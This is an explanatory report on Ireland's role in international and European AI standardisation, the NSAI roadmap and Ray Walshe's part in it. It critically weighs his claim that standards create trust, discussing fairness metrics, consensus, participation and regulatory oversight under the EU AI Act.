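The new dates are fixed, so if the standards were delayed again, companies would have duties but no harmonised standards to follow. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, JTC 21 would have to finish the remaining standards by the beginning of September 2027 for them to have legal effect when the hiring rules start. Even then, companies would have almost no time to apply them.

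### Ireland's influence runs mostly through SC 42

NSAI set up its AI mirror committee in 2018. Dublin hosted an SC 42 plenary in 2019 and later a JTC 21 plenary. Ireland's more lasting role is in WG 3, SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. An Irish expert chairs the group as convenor, and NSAI provides its secretariat, which organises meetings and circulates drafts. Ireland held both roles in 2023 and, according to NSAI's *Annual Report 2025*, still held them in 2025.

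WG 3 handles many of the subjects that the AI Act covers. In mid-2023 it was responsible for at least 15 documents, published or in progress, on topics such as bias, transparency, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. Six of the nine SC 42 documents on JTC 21's list came from WG 3. Ireland therefore helped run the group that supplied much of Europe's early material, although a convenor must be neutral and a secretariat does not write the text.

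Ireland supplied a project editor for ISO/IEC 42001, which became SC 42's best-known standard, but the Commission then judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty. Adopting an international document as a European standard does not give it legal effect under the Act, and Ireland's posts in SC 42 matter less as JTC 21 has to write more of its own standards.

In 2023 NSAI reported that Irish experts were active in JTC 21's working groups and had taken part in discussions of the Commission's request. The Irish leadership posts that NSAI listed for 2025 included several in SC 42 but none in JTC 21. The two new SC 42 posts were convenor of the group on foundational standards and convenor of a joint AI group with ISO's financial services committee. NSAI also planned to host the JTC 1 plenary in Dublin in November 2026, with more than 100 delegates.

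### The 2023 roadmap

In 2020 the Irish enterprise department asked NSAI to lead a "Top Team on Standards in AI", a panel of experts from companies, universities and public bodies. The national AI strategy of July 2021 gave the team the job of publishing a roadmap, and NSAI published it two years later. It contains ten actions, most of them for NSAI itself. The main ones were to:

- publish guidance showing which standards correspond to which parts of the AI Act, by early 2024 if the standards were ready;
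- prepare to become a notified body for AI and offer certification to Irish companies;
- increase Irish influence in international committees, and bring more small companies, lawyers and ethicists into the national one;
- look into paying travel costs for independent experts, researchers and civil society;
- persuade researchers to include standards work in their funding proposals.

The roadmap also called for the government to designate its AI regulators early and for the future national AI authority to develop a tool for working out whether a system is high-risk.

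Some of the measures of success were weak. One was the volume of AI standards sold in Ireland, which might show interest but not whether anybody had made a safer product. Another was the share of Europe's high-risk systems assessed by an Irish notified body, which would reward NSAI for winning business.

Ireland's clearest progress since then has been in influence. It has gained posts in SC 42, and by 2025 the AI committee was NSAI's largest information technology committee. NSAI did not break down the membership, so it is unclear whether the committee had become more diverse. Help for small companies had moved slowly. Three years after the roadmap, NSAI was still planning to talk to stakeholders in 2026 about how to support these companies.

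The guidance on standards could not have been complete by early 2024, since the first harmonised standard was more than two years away. NSAI's 2025 report does not mention the guidance, the certification schemes or an application to become a notified body for AI, but the report is about standards committees and might not cover certification. The deadline for the notified body was the date the Act's duties apply, which is now December 2027 at the earliest.

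The plan for a notified body has also proved narrower than it first appeared. NSAI's chief executive, Geraldine Larkin, wrote in the roadmap's foreword that companies would demonstrate the conformity of high-risk systems through notified bodies, but many, like the hiring firm, will assess their own systems. NSAI's best opportunity is probably in medical devices, where it was already a notified body in 2023. Under certain conditions, the amendment lets such bodies assess AI in the products they cover for 18 months from 27 July 2026 before they need a separate designation under the AI Act.

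### Walshe's documented part

Walshe was a member of the Top Team. The roadmap's Annex A lists "Ray Walshe, DCU" among 53 participants, three of them from his university. NSAI staff drafted the document from the team's discussions and did not attribute recommendations to individuals. The proposal to pay experts' travel costs resembles what StandICT.eu does. Walshe knew that programme well, but so did others on the team, and the idea could also have come from anyone who had paid their own travel costs to attend a meeting.

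NSAI also credited unnamed Irish experts with leading roles in international big data standards, a description that fits Walshe's work as an editor. None of the big data documents he edited was on JTC 21's list in 2023.

Neither the roadmap nor NSAI's 2025 report mentions a role for Walshe in JTC 21. The report lists leadership posts without names, so he could have taken part as an ordinary expert. His closest formal connection to the Act was probably as SC 42's liaison to the Commission. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission decided it needed something else.

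## Why does Walshe think standards create trust, and is he right?

Walshe's argument has four steps. Experts agree on the best way of doing something and publish it as a standard. Companies that follow the standard make systems that work together. People come to trust products built this way, and lawmakers can then rely on the standard when they regulate. Walshe is right that following a standard helps systems work together. His claim that this leads to trust is the weakest step, because systems can work together perfectly and still treat people unfairly. His claims about expert agreement and regulation are harder to defend for AI than for older technologies.

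Walshe makes this case in texts from 2016 to January 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They do not show what he thinks of the final Act, today's general-purpose models or extreme risks from AI.

### From mobile phones to "confidence, quality and trust"

In 2016 Walshe and Jane Kernan, a computing lecturer at DCU, argued that people see standardised products as more dependable, which increases confidence, sales and the use of new technology. They added that standards keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and that regulators use them to protect consumers. One of their examples was GSM, the mobile phone technology developed under the European standards body ETSI. Its designers intended it for Europe, but the rest of the world soon adopted it, and travellers could use their phones abroad.

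GSM is a good example of interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, but it is a less useful guide to trust in AI. A traveller finds out within seconds whether a phone works, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot tell whether the software that ranked the applications was fair.

Walshe and Kernan also repeated the story, probably a legend, that the standard railway gauge goes back to ruts left by Roman chariots. If true, it would mainly show that people keep a standard because changing it is expensive, which does not make the standard best practice.

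In a 2019 interview with Irish Tech News, Walshe made an economic case for standards and did not mention trust. He said standards bring down trade barriers and support growth through "interoperability of goods, services and technologies". He also urged experts with some time to spare to contact NSAI and join a committee.

By 2022, Walshe was again linking standards to trust. In his slides from that year, he defined a standard as "best practice by consensus" and wrote that "Standardization = Interoperability". He argued that companies put standards into their products so that citizens "get out confidence, quality and trust". He applied this to data of every kind, calling medical, manufacturing and farm data "just DATA".

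The slides also describe Gaia-X, a European project for sharing data. Its members keep their data where it is, share it only when necessary and all follow the same rules. Standards can create trust here, since a hospital will be more willing to share scans with a company that follows the same rules on storage and access. But this is trust between organisations that handle data, and a patient also wants to know whether the diagnosis is right.

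### Is there a best practice to agree on?

A committee can only write down the best practice if somebody knows what it is. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why this is hard to know for AI. The same model can give different answers to the same question. Developers can suppress this variation in a laboratory by fixing the random settings and software versions, but a live service with changing loads and frequent updates will not behave the same way. The tests are also immature. Models can score well on a benchmark by matching surface patterns, then do much worse when the data change slightly.

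Some of SC 42's documents reflect this uncertainty. Goodman (2023) examined three of them in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, a law article about the draft AI Act. A report on bias describes ways to measure it but does not specify which to use or how much bias is too much. A report on the robustness of neural networks describes the subject as an open area of research. Draft guidance on risk management recommends reducing risks to "an acceptable level" but does not define one.

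This comparison is a little unfair, because two of the three documents are technical reports, which cannot set requirements. But Goodman had a good reason for choosing them, because the chair of JTC 21 had named them as likely foundations for the harmonised standards.

Bisconti and Galisai still think that AI needs standards. Without them, every company has to invent its own proof that its system is good enough, and every assessor has to judge that proof from scratch. They propose changing what counts as a reproducible test. A system's outputs could differ each time, but its measured properties would have to stay stable.

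A tester could run the firm's software for ranking job applicants on a fixed set of CVs and record what share of the qualified applicants reach the shortlist. The tester would then change the CV layouts, the hardware and the random settings, and report how much that share changes. A few applicants may swap places without much harm, but if the share varies between 60% and 90%, the firm has a problem that another laboratory could confirm.

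This is a sensible way to deal with variation, but software that rejects the same qualified people every time would pass a stability test. Somebody also has to decide what result is good enough.

Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General standards would specify what to measure, and standards for each sector would set the limits. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. Walshe's "just DATA" goes too far, because medical and farm data can share a format but need different limits on error. Where nobody knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai would have companies release a system in stages and watch for harm.

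Walshe's first step therefore works better for some subjects than others. This may be why the first harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management, where committees could draw on long experience with other products. They have much less experience to draw on for testing whether a neural network is robust.

### Compatible systems can share the same bias

Two hospitals could exchange scans without losing any data and still use diagnostic systems that both miss disease in the same group of patients. Compatibility could even make this worse, because a second hospital could more easily adopt the first one's faulty model.

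The best evidence for Walshe's view comes from the pandemic. Goodman describes how researchers rushed to build AI tools to diagnose COVID-19. Many trained models meant for adults on scans of children without the disease, and the models learned to recognise children instead of COVID-19. Incompatible formats and missing documentation had made the data hard to find, link and check. Common data standards would have made such mistakes easier to catch, though someone would still have had to check the data.

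Interoperability can help people check whether a system deserves trust, but it cannot replace that check. Walshe later co-wrote *Future Standardisation Education* (Assunção, Blind and colleagues, 2023), which makes a more careful version of the claim. It calls interoperability a "baseline goal" and separately proposes standards on the transparency of training data and other components, to make AI systems more predictable and easier to trust. The report has 21 authors, so it is impossible to say which proposals were his.

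Trust also differs from trustworthiness. The 2016 claim was that people *perceive* standardised products as more dependable. That perception helps the seller even if it is wrong, but it helps the buyer only if the product really is better. Walshe's texts give no figures on whether AI products built to a standard do less harm than others.

Companies disagree about how standards affect trust. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI applications. Established health and legal technology companies thought regulation could increase trust in the market, while newer companies feared that standards would hold back innovation. Both groups were predicting the market's reaction, and the study did not include interviews with the people their products are used on.

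### Who takes part in the consensus

Consensus requires an absence of sustained opposition, so people who cannot attend meetings cannot block it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns for transparency, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wants the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft harmonised standards, and to ensure that consultants name their clients. It also wants the minutes and working documents made public.

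The Ombudsman sent the European Commission questions about the complaint in September 2025. The Commission replied by defending the role of industry, arguing that companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It also refused to support applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude the companies that make AI systems. That is a reasonable objection to banning company experts, but it doesn't apply to publishing who employs them.

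The Commission also cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is limited because the Commission holds no official figures on affiliations and gave no response rate. "Independents" may include consultants, and the campaigners want to know who their clients are. The number of experts is also a poor guide to who writes the drafts or has time for every meeting.

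Kilian and colleagues found a different imbalance. Only a small fraction of the companies they interviewed took an active part in AI standards work, and most of the small and medium-sized ones did so "rarely" or "irregularly". They lacked money and knowledge of the process, and several thought it favoured large corporations. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has a stake in the subject, and 23 organisations is a small sample. But the finding is compatible with the questionnaire, because a committee can have many academics and campaigners but very few people from start-ups.

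Kilian and colleagues recommend more public money for small companies that take part in standardisation. They consider StandICT.eu's grants too small and not aimed specifically at start-ups.

JTC 21 has tried to widen participation. It set up the inclusiveness group in January 2023, on the initiative of the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards, which represents small companies. A trade union representative chairs the group, and its newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. Small Business Standards has a more powerful role elsewhere: it convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives it an average of €1.65 million a year for work on standards of all kinds, and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million.

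These organisations can influence a text but, as Goodman points out, have no vote. They can also find it harder to get into international committees. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that some ISO and IEC committees have refused liaison status to the trade unions, Small Business Standards and the environmental group ECOS. These refusals can also affect European rules, because the European bodies adopt many international standards.

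If more people took part, "best practice by consensus" would more accurately describe what committees do, but it would still be unclear whether a committee should be making the decision at all.

### Choices about rights

EU product law usually separates political choices from technical ones. In Goodman's example of toys, the law sets the maximum amount of a hazardous chemical that may pass from a toy to a child, and a standard sets out how to stay below it. The AI Act sets no such limit on bias. It leaves open what Goodman calls "hard normative questions", choices between competing interests or different ideas of fairness.

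One of these choices is mathematical. Suppose an AI system screens two groups of 1,000 people for a disease that 100 people in the first group have and 300 in the second. In each group, it finds 80% of the sick people, and 80% of the people it flags are sick.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 300 |
| Sick people flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Healthy people flagged | 20 | 60 |
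| All healthy people | 900 | 700 |
| Share of healthy people flagged | 2.2% | 8.6% |

A healthy person in the second group is almost four times as likely to receive a false alarm. The developers could adjust the system to equalise the false alarm rates, but a positive result would then mean different things in the two groups. A system that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness when a disease is more common in one group. A standard can specify how to calculate each figure, but choosing which to equalise is a judgement about who should bear the errors.

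Hennessy and Mügge likewise argue that how much bias is acceptable is an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. Goodman adds a legal problem from the 1958 *Meroni* case, in which the EU's top court ruled against delegating discretionary power in a way that transfers responsibility for the choice. Standards bodies may therefore avoid setting limits on bias even if they think they could.

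The Commission's answer is to supervise the standards process. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. The European Parliament and member states can formally object to a harmonised standard after the Commission has cited it. Hennessy and Mügge agree that the Commission has been unusually involved because fundamental rights are at stake, but they warn that this involvement could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. Supervision can also catch a bad choice, but it does not settle who should have made that choice.

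Assunção and colleagues recommended additional review for any standard involving UN human rights. In doing so, they usefully acknowledged that technical consensus may not be enough, but they did not say who would do the review or what would happen to a standard that failed it.

Goodman would rely less on standards bodies and more on regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Lessons from these tests could become rules of thumb like the "four-fifths rule" that US agencies have used in employment cases since 1978. If hiring software shortlists 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below four fifths and gives the agency a reason to investigate. The result does not prove discrimination, and the employer may have a good explanation.

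Such rules give companies less certainty than a harmonised standard, as Goodman admits, and a sandbox covers only particular uses. But rules and standards could be combined, with a standard defining how to count applicants and calculate the rates, and a regulator or legislature choosing the 80% threshold. Lawmakers could then rely on technical committees for the measurement without also letting them decide what is fair.

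### Surveys and teaching

Walshe also wanted regular surveys of existing standards. In June 2021 he called exercises like the observatory's AI catalogue "crucial" because the technology changes constantly, according to StandICT.eu (2021). He also wanted to bring experts together instead of creating new working groups. He told a conference at around the same time that the key was "collaboration and not duplication", as ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported.

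This follows from his belief in interoperability. If two committees standardise the same thing differently, systems that follow different standards may not work together. Assunção and colleagues described a related problem in new fields, where groups use different words for the same thing. They also complained that relying on liaisons between standards bodies, a role Walshe himself had held, leads to "minimal collaboration".

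Some duplication is useful. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, for example, overlap but serve different purposes. When a survey finds an overlap, people still have to judge whether there is a good reason for it.

Walshe's second demand was for more teaching about standards. Assunção and colleagues developed this in a report after a three-hour online workshop on 18 January 2023, where Walshe chaired the session on education. The report was dated the next day, in time for a meeting of the Commission's standardisation forum on 20 January. They wrote that experienced experts were retiring, that the number of students was falling, and that the subject was hard to fit into a university curriculum because it touches so many disciplines.

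They proposed that universities count standards work when considering academics for promotion. They said practitioners should help with the teaching, and students of subjects such as the Internet of Things could take a short module on standards. A professional body, like those for engineers, might make standards work a more attractive career. They wanted a plan covering 10 to 15 years but gave no budget or target for the number of experts.

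The plan would finish between 2033 and 2038 on that schedule, long after the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems take effect. Training also would not pay for anyone's time on a committee. Credit towards promotion could help sooner, because it would give academics who already have the expertise a reason to use it.
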